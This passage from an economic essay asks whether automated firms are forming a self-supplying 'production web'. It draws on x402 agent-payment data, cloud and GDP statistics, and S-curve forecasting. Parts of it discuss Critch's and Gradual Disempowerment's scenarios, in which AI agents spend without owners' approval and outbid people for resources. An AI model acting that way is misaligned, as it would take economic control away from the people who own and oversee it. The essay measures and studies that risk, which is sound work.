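Ling and colleagues measured several properties that differ between such drawings. Reciprocity is the tendency of recipients to also pay those who paid them. In the web, 4 of the 10 links have a return link, because the steel mill and the power company buy from each other, and so do the robot maker and the computing company. The core is the group of firms that can all reach one another by following payments from payer to recipient. Overlap is the number of customers two sellers share, divided by the number of different customers they have between them. The robot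 maker and the power company have four customers between them and share two, so their overlap is 0.5.

| Measure | Star | Web | x402 payments on Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | No return links | 4 links in 10 | 0.025, or about 1 link in 40 |
| Division into payers and recipients | Perfect | Impossible, since every firm is both | 0.964 of the maximum |
| Core | Empty | All five firms | Almost empty |
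| Overlap between sellers | Only one seller | 0.5 for robots and power | 0.0036 on average among the 40 largest recipients |

Some of these measures can miss a closed loop. If each of the five firms bought only from the next one in the circuit, reciprocity would be zero, although the firms would still supply one another. The steel and robot companies that trade only with each other would count as perfectly divided, with one on each side, because the usual measure of division doesn't depend on which way the money flows. The core would include both loops, so it is the most useful of these measures for detecting a production web.

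### The network on Base

The network on Base contained 536,690 wallets and 718,668 links, where a link is a payer and a recipient with at least one payment between them. It looked like the star on every measure. The typical pair of large recipients had no payer in common. When Ling and colleagues grouped wallets by where most of their payments went, they found stars, each with a hub in the middle. The 20 largest stars carried 93% of all payments.

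Operators paying their own wallets made most of the payments, but they are not the only reason the payment network has this shape. About 93% of payers belonged to no known operator cluster, and reciprocity counts each link once, regardless of how many payments it carried.

Ling and colleagues warn that an honest business can also have a star-shaped payment pattern. An electricity company with half a million customers would have one, because its customers sell it nothing and it pays for fuel from another account. The measures therefore can't distinguish real sales from fake ones. They do show that sellers bought little from one another through x402, although sellers could have paid suppliers by card or bank transfer.

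The network had one dense group of 94 wallets, each linked to at least 58 others in the group. Some of these wallets must have both paid and received, because if each had done only one or the other, the group would have needed at least 58 payers and 58 recipients, or 116 wallets. None of the large hubs belonged to the group. Its shape is compatible with either a small market or one operator's wallets paying each other.

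### Whether sellers also buy

The totals from Ling and colleagues imply that about 71,700 wallets both paid and received, since 491,587 wallets paid and 116,781 received in a network of only 536,690. Those wallets make up 61% of all recipients, far more than a set of perfect stars would contain.

The 71,700 wallets that both made and received payments are weaker evidence of trade than they look, because a wallet qualifies with just one payment in each direction, or by paying itself. They include lnpay's wallets, which received about $1.26 million in x402 payments, all but $314 of it from one another. The core is also almost empty, which means that money the 71,700 wallets passed on rarely returned to them.

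Newer data contain less evidence that sellers also buy. Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 recipients but only 16,892 payers on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026. Even if every payer was also a recipient, only about 20% of recipients bought anything through x402 with the same wallet that month.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports that the busiest recipient on Base received 13.2 million payments over 52 days, all from one wallet, and sent only six. The payer made almost three payments a second, day and night. The payments averaged about 0.7 cents and came in 183,820 different amounts. This variety suggests that the recipient charges by usage, though the ledger does not show what it charges for.

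At that average, the payments total about $92,000. Bitquery reports only $57,000 for all agent payments on Base and Polygon in August, but one-cent payments on Polygon alone add up to that much. Bitquery's total therefore seems to exclude Base, and the real figure was probably about twice as high.

The Polygon payments went back and forth between a few hundred payers and a few dozen recipients. Excluding these and the pair on Base, Bitquery counted about 2.2 million agent payments a month, among thousands of buyers and sellers on four blockchains. Most sellers could not have bought much with their earnings. The median recipient on Base collected $2.50 in August, while the market-report agent in the earlier example spent $60 a month on computing alone.

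Records of known agents add little evidence. Xiong and colleagues found no recorded x402 income for most agents in the public registry, although their method misses payments that pass through an escrow account. Jin and colleagues examined the wallets of agents that offer tools to other agents. Of the transactions they could classify, 68% moved tokens or gave permission to move them, and 31% were trades on crypto exchanges. That looks more like managing crypto holdings than buying supplies. However, they left more than half of the transactions unclassified and counted only transactions the wallets submitted themselves. Facilitators submit most x402 payments, so any purchases these agents made through facilitators would be missing.

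In one set of figures, Solana looks more like a market than Base does. Bitquery counted more than 800,000 payments of a cent or less on Solana on one day in August, and no recipient took more than 5.4% of them, whereas one recipient took 71% on Base. But the Solana count covers every transfer of that size whose network fee someone else paid, including spam. Ling and colleagues counted only payments through known facilitators and found that one recipient took 64.5% of them. Copper's *Opening Bell* (2026), a newsletter from a crypto custody firm, describes what is probably the same wallet and reports that it sent the money on elsewhere, which would be a purchase only if the wallet received something in return.

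Four Pillars (2026), a crypto research firm, was more optimistic early that year, suggesting that agents might be starting to hire and pay one another. Its evidence was that two firms, Dexter and PayAI, accounted for most of the activity. But both are facilitators, which submit payments to the blockchain, and their share of payments would be the same whether the sellers were agents, people or the buyers themselves.

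### More payments from fewer payers

The number of payments in a month is the number of payers times the average number of payments each one makes. Growth is called extensive when it comes from more payers and intensive when it comes from more payments per payer. All the growth on Base in late 2025 was intensive.

| Month | Distinct payers | Payments per payer | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 | About 4 million |
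| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 | 64.3 million |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 | 43.0 million |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 | About 12 million |

Between October and December, the number of payers fell by 73%, but payments per payer rose fortyfold, so total payments grew almost elevenfold. The typical payer did not become forty times busier. The three wallets that paid themselves raised November's average from 313 payments per payer to 541.

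Ling and colleagues also looked for the dates on which the daily count changed abruptly. They compared the three weeks before and after each candidate date, then repeated the test on 159 ordinary dates to see how large a jump could arise by chance. These were the six largest movements:

| Date | Change in daily payments | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2025 | +1.46 million | PING, a token that buyers created by making x402 payments, launched |
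| 13 November 2025 | +1.96 million | Three wallets began paying themselves |
| 28 November 2025 | −1.79 million | The same wallets stopped |
| 8 December 2025 | +0.65 million | Two operators, lnpay and t54, sent large numbers of payments to their own hubs |
| 1 January 2026 | −0.68 million | Coinbase began charging for each settlement |
| 9 June 2026 | +0.40 million | One wallet began paying one recipient |

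The protocol's second version, announced on 11 December, had no visible effect on the count. The pair of wallets behind the June jump may not be the pair Bitquery found, whose payments began in mid-July.

Only the October jump brought in many new payers, and they came to speculate on tokens. At the time, Dune reported 3.6 million payments worth $3.9 million for the month, or just over a dollar each. Creating a token doesn't supply anyone with an input, so a large number of payers is no better evidence of a production web than a large number of payments.

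Ling and colleagues treat extensive growth as the sign of real adoption. That makes sense for a service that hopes to attract customers, but a production web could grow without it. Fifty automated firms might buy more and more from one another without any new firm joining. As the group came to meet more of its own needs, however, each firm would buy from more of the others. On Base, 491,587 payers had 718,668 links over 280 days, or about 1.5 recipients per payer, which is fewer suppliers than even the mine in the five-firm web needs.

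The number of payments levelled off at about 145,500 a day in the first half of 2026. Hodge estimated that the number of agents making payments rose in the spring, peaked around the middle of the year and then fell. Throughout, these agents together spent only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

### What the agents bought

Hodge also sorted the recipients he could identify on Base by what they sold. In late 2025, most of the money went to token launches and a single AI-analysis service. In the first half of 2026, it went mainly to one payment contract. AI services returned in the middle of the year, but they received the money through a router, an intermediary that forwards payments to other services. Each time, one or two recipients were enough to change the whole mix, so a shift between categories is weak evidence of what agents in general need.

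FintecDaily's Chinese-language article *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports that, in a later Chainalysis study, the largest category of purchases was model inference, which means paying for each answer an AI model produces. Data and search came next, and the study also found purchases of market data and of security audits for blockchain programs. American wallets made 88% of the inference payments. Wallets in China accounted for about 90% of the audits, most of which came from one service, AgentLISA.

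Agents use up inference themselves, much as Korinek's machines use electricity. If one agent bought inference from a second, which bought its computing from a third, that would be a small step towards agents supplying themselves. But FintecDaily links the American lead to the market position of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are run by people. When an agent pays one of these companies directly, the money leaves the group of automated firms at the first sale.

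There is almost no sign of physical inputs. None of Hodge's categories covers materials, land or machinery. The clearest exception is a demonstration described on the blog of BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services. A robot called Bits detected that its battery was low and went to a charging station that advertised its price per kilowatt-hour through x402. The robot paid from its own wallet without a person approving the purchase. Circle, the company that issues USDC, settled the payments later in batches, so the public ledger might not show them individually. The early trade in Critch's story includes power, and the robot did buy power, but one battery charge in a demonstration doesn't show that robots are regular customers anywhere.

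The absence of materials purchases from these records is weak evidence about how automated firms obtain materials, because few companies would buy steel through a protocol designed for payments of a cent. It does mean that growth in x402 payments so far has been growth in digital services.

The timing of payments offers some evidence of whose needs the purchases served. Ling and colleagues measured how much each payer's activity varied over 24 hours. For the typical customer of a catalogue service with no known link to an operator, the variation was equivalent to the hourly rate rising to about 179% of its average and falling to about 21%. For payers in the fictitious tier, the range was only about 92% to 108%. This suggests that much of the trade that looks independent still follows people's waking hours. A steel mill and a robot maker that supplied each other would have no reason to slow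 down at night. However, a script scheduled for office hours would produce the same daily pattern, and the comparison covers only payers with at least 50 payments.

### Returning wallets and larger payments

Chainalysis found two trends that seem more encouraging for agent commerce. First, wallets are more likely to stay in use. According to FintecDaily, the share of wallets that owners topped up within 30 days of first funding them rose from 70.6% in the third quarter of 2025 to 89.3% in the second quarter of 2026. GOAT Network reports that Chainalysis also measured a roughly fourfold improvement in retention over six months. Second, the median time between a wallet's creation and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes. FintecDaily concludes that x402 is turning from a novelty into a routine way for agents to pay.

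Wallets that pay their own operator are the most likely to stay active. Among payers active for more than a week, Ling and colleagues found that 94% of those in this fictitious tier were still active after four weeks, compared with 80% of those in internal clusters and 59% of customers of catalogue services. Retention would therefore rise if operators' wallets replaced ordinary customers. The departure of people who came for PING would also raise it.

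Repeat funding has the same weakness. In one cluster, the hub funded a payer and got its money back 16 seconds later, so a payer like this constantly needs new money. A wallet that starts paying 18 minutes after its creation was probably set up by software to make payments, but the software could belong to a company with real agents or to someone inflating a count.

The figures for sellers are somewhat better evidence of a lasting market. Bitquery found that about 1,300 recipients on Base had at least ten payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still trading a month later. Only 4.6% of the recipients with fewer than ten payments in July received anything in August. Some of the busier recipients may be operators' hubs, which also last, but the group is small enough for researchers to contact its members and ask what they sell and what they buy in order to sell it.

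Payments above $1 also rose to about 95% of total value, while the share from payments between 10 cents and $1 fell from 46% to 4%. GOAT Network takes this as a sign of purposeful purchases of data, inference and bookings. FintecDaily suggests the larger payments are for hourly rental of computer chips and bulk purchases of data.

A few large flows could have produced the same shift. The facilitator Meridian handled less than 0.1% of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base, but almost 7% of the value. The 95% figure also comes from the period when Hodge found that most of the money went to one payment contract, although it is unclear from the available figures whether these were the same payments. 87% of all payments were still for ten cents or less.

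It is also unclear whether agents make the larger payments. Bitquery uses price to distinguish human buyers from agents, assuming that people pay in dollars and agents in fractions of a cent. In August, one company's checkout service on Base collected $5.3 million for 26 merchants, in payments averaging $32, through the same kind of signed transfer that x402 uses. If Bitquery's assumption is right, the growth in larger payments may mostly come from people shopping.

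## Company and national statistics, and the trade that public ledgers miss

Public ledgers overstate some machine trade and miss most of the rest. A company that uses an AI model to answer its customers usually gets one monthly bill from the model's provider and pays it by card or bank transfer. Its software may request a million answers that month without adding any entries to a blockchain.

### Bills, orders and internal use

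Rented computing is the easiest of these purchases to estimate. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm Synergy that cloud infrastructure services took in $167.7 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of it for AI. That third is roughly $56 billion, or about $25 million an hour. x402's recorded total since its launch, about $53 million, equals a little over two hours of that AI spending.

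Even a small sample of ordinary companies spends more on AI than is paid through x402. According to Investimenti Magazine's *AI, investimenti e importazioni* (2026), hundreds of customers of Emburse, which sells expense-management software, spent $56.2 million on AI in the same quarter, twice as much as in the first quarter. But this figure, like the cloud estimate, doesn't show how much agents chose to buy. A manager may have signed the contract, and employees may have typed most of the questions.

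Some of the companies that sell this computing also buy it from their rivals. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), which uses the same Synergy data, puts Anthropic's share of the cloud market at 2% and SpaceX and xAI's at 3%, or roughly $3 billion and $5 billion in the quarter. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI developers also rent capacity from Amazon and Microsoft. Sellers that also buy were hard to find on Base, but in the cloud market they are among the largest firms. People run all of these firms, so two-way trade doesn't prove that a production web exists either.

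Card payments by agents are at a much earlier stage. As of December 2025, Visa had completed only "hundreds" of them with its partners, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce* (2026) shows that Visa was still testing such payments in November 2026, with more than 140 participants. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief executive said volumes were growing every week but were not yet significant. Those volumes could still be larger than x402's, because even $100 million, nearly twice everything x402 has recorded, could be insignificant to a network that handles trillions of dollars a year.

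Companies have also sent each other orders and invoices electronically for decades. A supermarket's stock system can order milk when fewer than 200 cartons are left, and the dairy's system can accept the order and bill for it. These systems follow fixed rules and are not agents, but their payments are as hard to tell apart from agents' payments in bank statements as on a public ledger.

Some newer payment systems use a blockchain but record little of their activity on it. Tempo, a payment network that works with Stripe, lets an agent open a session, make many payments and settle them together. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* (2026), the ledger then shows two transactions, whether the agent made ten payments or ten thousand.

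When a company uses computing in its own data centres, there is no bill to record. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) include this computing in *Measuring the AI Economy* by estimating its value from electricity use. They converted the electricity that American AI data centres use into hours of work by each type of chip, then multiplied the hours by that chip's rental price. This gave $37 billion for 2023, $90 billion for 2024 and $219 billion for 2025. A second estimate, based on chip sales, roughly agreed once they allowed for its global coverage.

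Agents can also coordinate without payment. In Anthropic's office shop, for example, one agent decided whether to grant requests for leniency toward another agent's customers.

### Two markets that machines already run

Deals between machines are routine on stock exchanges and in online advertising. When someone opens a web page, the publisher's software offers the advertising space, programs acting for advertisers bid, and the winner's advertisement appears within a fraction of a second. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which TelecomTV attributes $30.7 billion to Google Cloud. Most of the other $97 billion came from advertising, much of which Google sells by auction. At that rate, Google takes in x402's recorded total in under an hour and a half. Share trading totals are even larger, but they are a poorer guide to what traders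 earn. If a trading program buys 1,000 shares at $100 and sells them at $100.01, and does this five times in a minute, the exchange records about $1 million of trade and the program's owner gains $50.

These markets support both sides of the dispute between Critch and Christiano. Competition over speed pushed people out of individual deals, as Critch would predict, because an advertiser who insisted on approving each bid would miss every auction. But a shoe company still sets its bidding program to find people who want shoes, funds it from shoe sales and can switch it off. Trading profits still go to the owners of the trading firm. These programs are narrow, however, and one that can only bid for advertising space cannot hire a supplier or buy a power station, so a company's control over it is weak evidence about control over agents that can.

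A test based on volume could not distinguish these markets from a production web. Advertising auctions passed $50 billion a year in deals between machines years ago, and would have done so with or without a production web, so using that figure as the threshold would give a likelihood ratio of about 1. A higher threshold has the same problem, because ordinary businesses also grow. Excluding these two markets by name would work only until people automated another. A useful test must require something both markets lack, such as automated firms that spend their earnings on inputs from one another without their owners' direction.

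### AI's share of output

Other measures could cover trade that never reaches a public ledger. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, alongside the share that goes to workers. They also suggest measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending.

Official statistics have only begun to address the first. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the American national accounts have no line item for AI. Arora (2026), director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year. They will cover the production of AI, including data centre construction, algorithm development and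 energy use. Kulveit and colleagues ask a wider question, because AI can also do work inside other industries. If an agent takes over a bakery's bookkeeping, the accounts record the value of that work as part of the bakery's output.

The closest existing estimate is the "AI GDP" of Korinek and McKelvey. They treat AI as a separate economy that trades with the human one. It imports electricity, computing and maintenance, and its investment is the training of new models. They estimate that AI GDP was roughly $250 billion in 2025, about 0.8% of American GDP. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company, but did this research in his academic posts.

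In principle, this framework could reveal a production web, because as a machine economy came to need people less, it would import less per dollar of output. The framework can't show this as it stands, because it classifies all electricity and maintenance as imports from the human economy, even power from a fully automated company.

The AI economy also looks very different after adjustment for quality. Korinek and McKelvey find that spending on AI computing grew by about 144% a year, but that quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000%. Most of the difference comes from falling prices. For a model of a given ability, the price per token, or word fragment, fell by 97% a year, so a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, which reduces the gain to

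35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16 times as much output per dollar

Combined with the growth in spending, this means quality-adjusted inference output grew about 39-fold each year. Any rapidly improving technology would produce such growth, and Korinek and McKelvey warn that better benchmark scores may not translate into economic value. AI's share in current dollars is the better guide to whether machines command a growing part of the economy's resources.

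Revenue also leaves out some of the value that AI creates for people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites experiments that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain much more than AI companies earn. Some of AI's growing output therefore reaches people directly, without appearing in GDP.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the network-adjusted capital share, a measure closer to self-supply, which it credits to Trammell. It estimates how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. A data centre with no staff would pay no wages but would still fall short of a perfect score, because people work in the power station and chip factory that supply it.

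The BEA already has part of what such a calculation needs. *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure* traces the labour and capital behind each kind of final purchase, including labour at suppliers further up the chain. It finds that investment relies heavily on workers without a college education, so people still do much of the work when companies build more machines. However, the method uses industry averages, so it would not distinguish a few automated steelmakers from the rest of the steel industry.

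### Decisions and spending that nobody approves

Data on the second measure, the fraction of major decisions that AI makes, are even scarcer. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) reports measurable growth in AI investment, AI use and robot numbers, but says that no comparable worldwide data exist on the tasks companies delegate to AI or on how often people override it.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) includes a questionnaire that could collect some of this information. It would ask companies what fraction of their recurring decisions AI recommends or makes. At the lowest level, people make all of these decisions. In the middle, AI recommends 10% to 30% of them and a person has to approve each one. At the highest level, software makes more than 55% of them and people review only the exceptions.

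Counting decisions this way would be a poor measure of who runs a company. If a retailer's software sets 10,000 prices in a day and its chief executive makes one decision, whether to buy a competitor, the retailer has automated more than 99.99% of that day's decisions. But the chief executive's decision may matter more than all the prices. A better survey would weight decisions by the money at stake and ask who can reverse them.

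The nearest regular series records only whether firms use AI. According to TechInformed (2026), just over 21% of American businesses in a Census Bureau survey said they used it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms have become better at predicting their own adoption. In late 2023, they expected the share using AI to rise by more than a quarter within six months, but it rose by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, which was close to the actual share.

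Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which would mean about 0.6% less labour. These answers do not suggest that many executives expect to hand their companies over to AI soon. They are weaker evidence about whether a few highly automated firms exist, because so few would hardly affect an average across 5,000.

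Asking about agents in particular would not solve the problem. Imagine three bakeries that all report using AI agents:

- The first has an agent that summarises customer reviews and cannot spend anything.
- The second has an agent that proposes $200,000 of purchases a month, and the owner approves each one.
- The third has an agent that spends up to $5,000 a month on ingredients as it sees fit.

A survey would record agent use at 100%. The second bakery would rank far ahead on how much its agents handle, but only the third has any unapproved spending. Averages across firms would also hide differences in size. Among the Emburse customers, ten accounts made up 58% of all AI spending, while the median customer spent $6,243 in the quarter. If spending by agents is similarly concentrated, a survey could miss most of it by leaving out a few companies.

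No regular data series on unsupervised AI spending seems to exist. Anyone who started one would first have to decide whether share-trading and advertising programs count. Kulveit and colleagues mention trading among the decisions people have already delegated to software. If share trading counts, the total would be huge from the start and would be a poor measure of agents' activity.

It is also unclear when a payment counts as supervised. A tool that Base launched in May 2026 lets agents propose x402 payments but requires the wallet's owner to confirm each one. CryptoSlate estimates that a confirmation takes 5 to 15 seconds, which costs 3 to 10 cents of a person's time at $25 an hour. Approving a one-cent weather forecast would therefore cost more than the forecast itself. Someone who clicked every five seconds could approve 720 payments an hour, and all of them would count as fully supervised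 even though the person could not have thought about any of them.

Standing limits take less effort than approving each purchase, and several payment companies have built tools for them. Google's AP2 standard lets a user sign instructions that set a price ceiling, a time window and the kinds of action an agent may take. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent keeps a record that links what the user authorised to what the agent did. If the companies that hold these records published totals, they could show how much agents spend without individual approval and how high their limits are.

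Agents' spending limits would be worth tracking over time. An agent that spends $980 of a $1,000 monthly budget makes each purchase unsupervised, but its owner decided in advance how much to risk. If the limit rose automatically with the agent's earnings and nobody had reviewed it for a year, the situation would be closer to the one Critch describes, in which boards meet less and less often.

### Wages, consumption and investment

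Records of the share of income that goes to workers go back much further than any measure of AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe the share as remarkably stable, at around 60% of American GDP for more than a century. It moved more in a narrower series covering private businesses outside farming, falling from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, according to the economic data company Haver Analytics (2026). Using data to early 2026, the company judges that a further fall because of AI "hasn't happened yet". So the share can drop by eight percentage points without a production web, and most of that drop came before companies had today's AI systems.

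Whether workers are losing ground depends partly on how labour's share of income is defined. econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, treats the decline as real and quotes the journalist Greg Ip, who found that hourly wages had risen 3% after inflation since the end of 2019, while profits had risen 50%. Tax Foundation (2026), a tax policy think tank, calculates labour's share after subtracting taxes and depreciation (the wear on buildings and equipment), and finds that it was within its historical range in the second quarter of 2026.

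Depreciation matters more than usual here because it is roughly what machines use up to keep going. In this invented example, a firm adds machines that wear out quickly:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $110 |
| Wages | $60 | $60 |
| Depreciation | $10 | $20 |
| Profit after depreciation | $30 | $30 |
| Labour's share of output | 60% | 55% |
| Labour's share after depreciation | 67% | 67% |

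Workers and owners receive what they did before, and all the extra output goes into replacing machines. The net share is the right measure for a dispute between workers and owners, but it would hide this shift, which is the most important change in a production web. A growing gap between the gross and net shares would therefore be more informative than either share alone. But the gap would also grow in an ordinary data centre boom, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

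A large production web should also reduce consumption's share of GDP and raise investment's share. That has not clearly happened. Consumer spending was 68% of American GDP in the 2018 figures that Korinek used, and it was still more than two thirds in the third quarter of 2026, according to HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026), a Japanese news report. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2% that quarter. The whole economy grew at 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A full year at those rates would reduce consumption's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

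The investment boom is nevertheless real. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the same quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and total business investment at 12.7%. Housing investment fell by 3.3%, its sixth fall in seven quarters, which the article attributes to high mortgage rates.

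*Gradual Disempowerment* raises the concern that AI could outbid people for scarce resources, and some signs of competition are already visible. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports shortages of construction workers and falling investment in buildings other than data centres. Prices of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, were rising at an annual rate of 13.1%. But the companies outbidding everyone else have human managers and shareholders, who expect to sell computing to customers. Any investment boom of this size would put the same pressure on prices.

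Strong consumption is also less reassuring than it looks, because wages don't explain it. The National Memo calculates that total wages rose only about 0.6% after inflation over the previous year, and argues that richer households were spending stock market gains. Consumption could stay strong for a long time in Critch's scenario too, as long as people had retirement packages or shares that paid out. Data on where households get their money would show the change earlier than data on spending.

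Imports make the national figures harder to interpret. GDP covers only what a country produces, so the accounts subtract the cost of a foreign chip from the investment in the data centre that uses it. Axios reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, and would have contributed more without the imported parts. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI-related investment added. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports that economists' estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 range from zero to 92%, mainly because of the difficulty of accounting for imports.

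A production web could also cross borders. If automated chipmakers in Asia and automated data centres in America supplied each other, each country's accounts would show healthy foreign trade. Only combined accounts would show that the trade was circular.

The size of the economy is an even greater obstacle. If a group of automated firms reinvested $50 billion a year, that sum would far exceed everything x402 has recorded, but it would be only 0.16% of a $31 trillion economy. Between its first and second estimates for the third quarter of 2026, the BEA raised annualized GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. That routine revision added about $67 billion to the estimated annual level of GDP, more than the group would reinvest in a year.

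## What early e-commerce and other new markets show about reading a small one

A group of automated firms too small to show up in GDP could still grow large, but its small size isn't evidence that it will. Online shopping made up 0.6% of American retail sales when the government first measured it, in late 1999, and now makes up nearly 18%. People who expect agents to take over much of the world's trade can argue from those figures that today's machine payments are simply early. Payment systems that later disappeared also started small, and for years their growth can look the same as that of a system that succeeds.

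### One curve, three unknowns

New products often follow an S-curve, an adoption path that starts slowly, accelerates and levels off at a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is the level of use at time t. The curve has three parameters: the ceiling L, the early growth rate k, and the midpoint t₀, when use reaches half of the ceiling. Use grows at a proportional rate of k × (1 − y/L). Far below the ceiling, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential whether the ceiling is high or low.

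Zvi Griliches made the curve famous among economists with *Hybrid Corn* (1957), a study of the higher-yielding seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s. He fitted a separate curve to each state and crop-reporting district, which reduced the differences between places to when adoption started, how fast it went and the ceiling at which it levelled off. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for different areas. The ceilings also differed between areas, so even a complete history from one place would not have given the ceiling in another.

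Suppose two technologies each have 0.01% of a market today and would double their share every year if nothing slowed them down. One can reach at most 2% of the market, and the other 50%.

| Year | Share with a 2% ceiling | Share with a 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100% | 0.0100% |
| 1 | 0.0199% | 0.0200% |
| 2 | 0.0394% | 0.0400% |
| 3 | 0.0773% | 0.0799% |
| 6 | 0.49% | 0.63% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 2.4% |
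| 10 | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| 15 | 2.0% | 43% |

After three years the shares differ by about 3%, although one technology will end up 25 times as large as the other. Even that gap can't tell someone which is which unless they already know the growth rate. If the smaller technology grew by 102% a year at first instead of 100%, the two curves would stay within 1% of each other for all three years. No count of machine payments is nearly that precise. Estimates of independent x402 trade on Base differ by a factor of about a hundred, depending on which payments they exclude.

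### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why more careful statistics would not solve this problem. Early data reveal a lot about the growth rate and almost nothing about the ceiling, and after the midpoint the reverse is true. In one of their examples, growth is exponential until use reaches half of the ceiling, then slows. Before that point, curves that differ only in their ceilings are identical, so even perfect measurements could not distinguish them.

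The first users may also behave differently from everyone else. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population with two groups, one with only a tenth of the people. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the two epidemics, yet the case counts matched for 18 days before diverging sharply. The developers who paid for data with x402 in its first year are a similarly small and unusual group, so their enthusiasm is little evidence of whether steelmakers will want to pay the same way.

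Forecasters who fit a curve anyway tend to place the midpoint close to the present, which puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. A July 2020 forecast put the eventual worldwide total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, or as an upper bound if there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance very early.

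Marketing researchers have found a similar bias with another S-curve. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that people's chance of buying a new product for the first time depends on how many others already have it. In each period,

fraction of remaining buyers who buy now = p + q × (fraction of all eventual buyers who already have)

where p represents people who buy on their own initiative and q represents imitation. The model gave good predictions of the size and timing of the sales peak when Bass applied it to historical data on eleven products. But it also needs the total number of eventual buyers, which nobody knows at the start.

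*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) reports that estimates of that total are often close to the number of people who have already bought. Across twelve innovations, each 10% rise in the number of buyers raised the estimated total by about 5%. In the paper's simulations, the estimate could be 20% too low under realistic conditions. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* finds that the estimates can also drift in the opposite direction, depending on how lopsided the adoption curve is, so adding a fixed percentage would not correct them.

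The physicist Theodore Modis warns of the same tendency in his section of *Forecasting* (2020). He says a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. By his own count in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 curves. He and Alain Debecker also ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to find out how uncertain the parameters are. Their rule of thumb for estimating that uncertainty, in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, applies only when the data cover at least half of the curve.

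Modis also points out that forecasters have to choose between a running total and a rate. A running total suits a product each household buys once. For something people keep using, such as the internet, he recommends the amount per month or year. Machine payments are also ongoing, but the best-known x402 figures are running totals, which can never fall. The total kept growing in December 2025 even though the monthly number of payments on Base fell by a third.

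Early forecasts can be good when the ceiling is estimated from something other than early sales. In 1992, before the American satellite television service DIRECTV launched, researchers forecast subscriptions by asking people whether they would buy one and by looking at how similar products had spread. According to *DIRECTV*, the forecast was quite good for the five years from 1994 to 1999. The equivalent for machine trade would be to ask purchasing managers which orders they would let an agent place and what that would save them. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a curve in which adoption depended only on time, and had tried one in which it depended directly on profit. The x402 data give some reason to share his doubt, since the daily count fell sharply when Coinbase began charging for settlement.

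### Online shopping, 1999 to 2026

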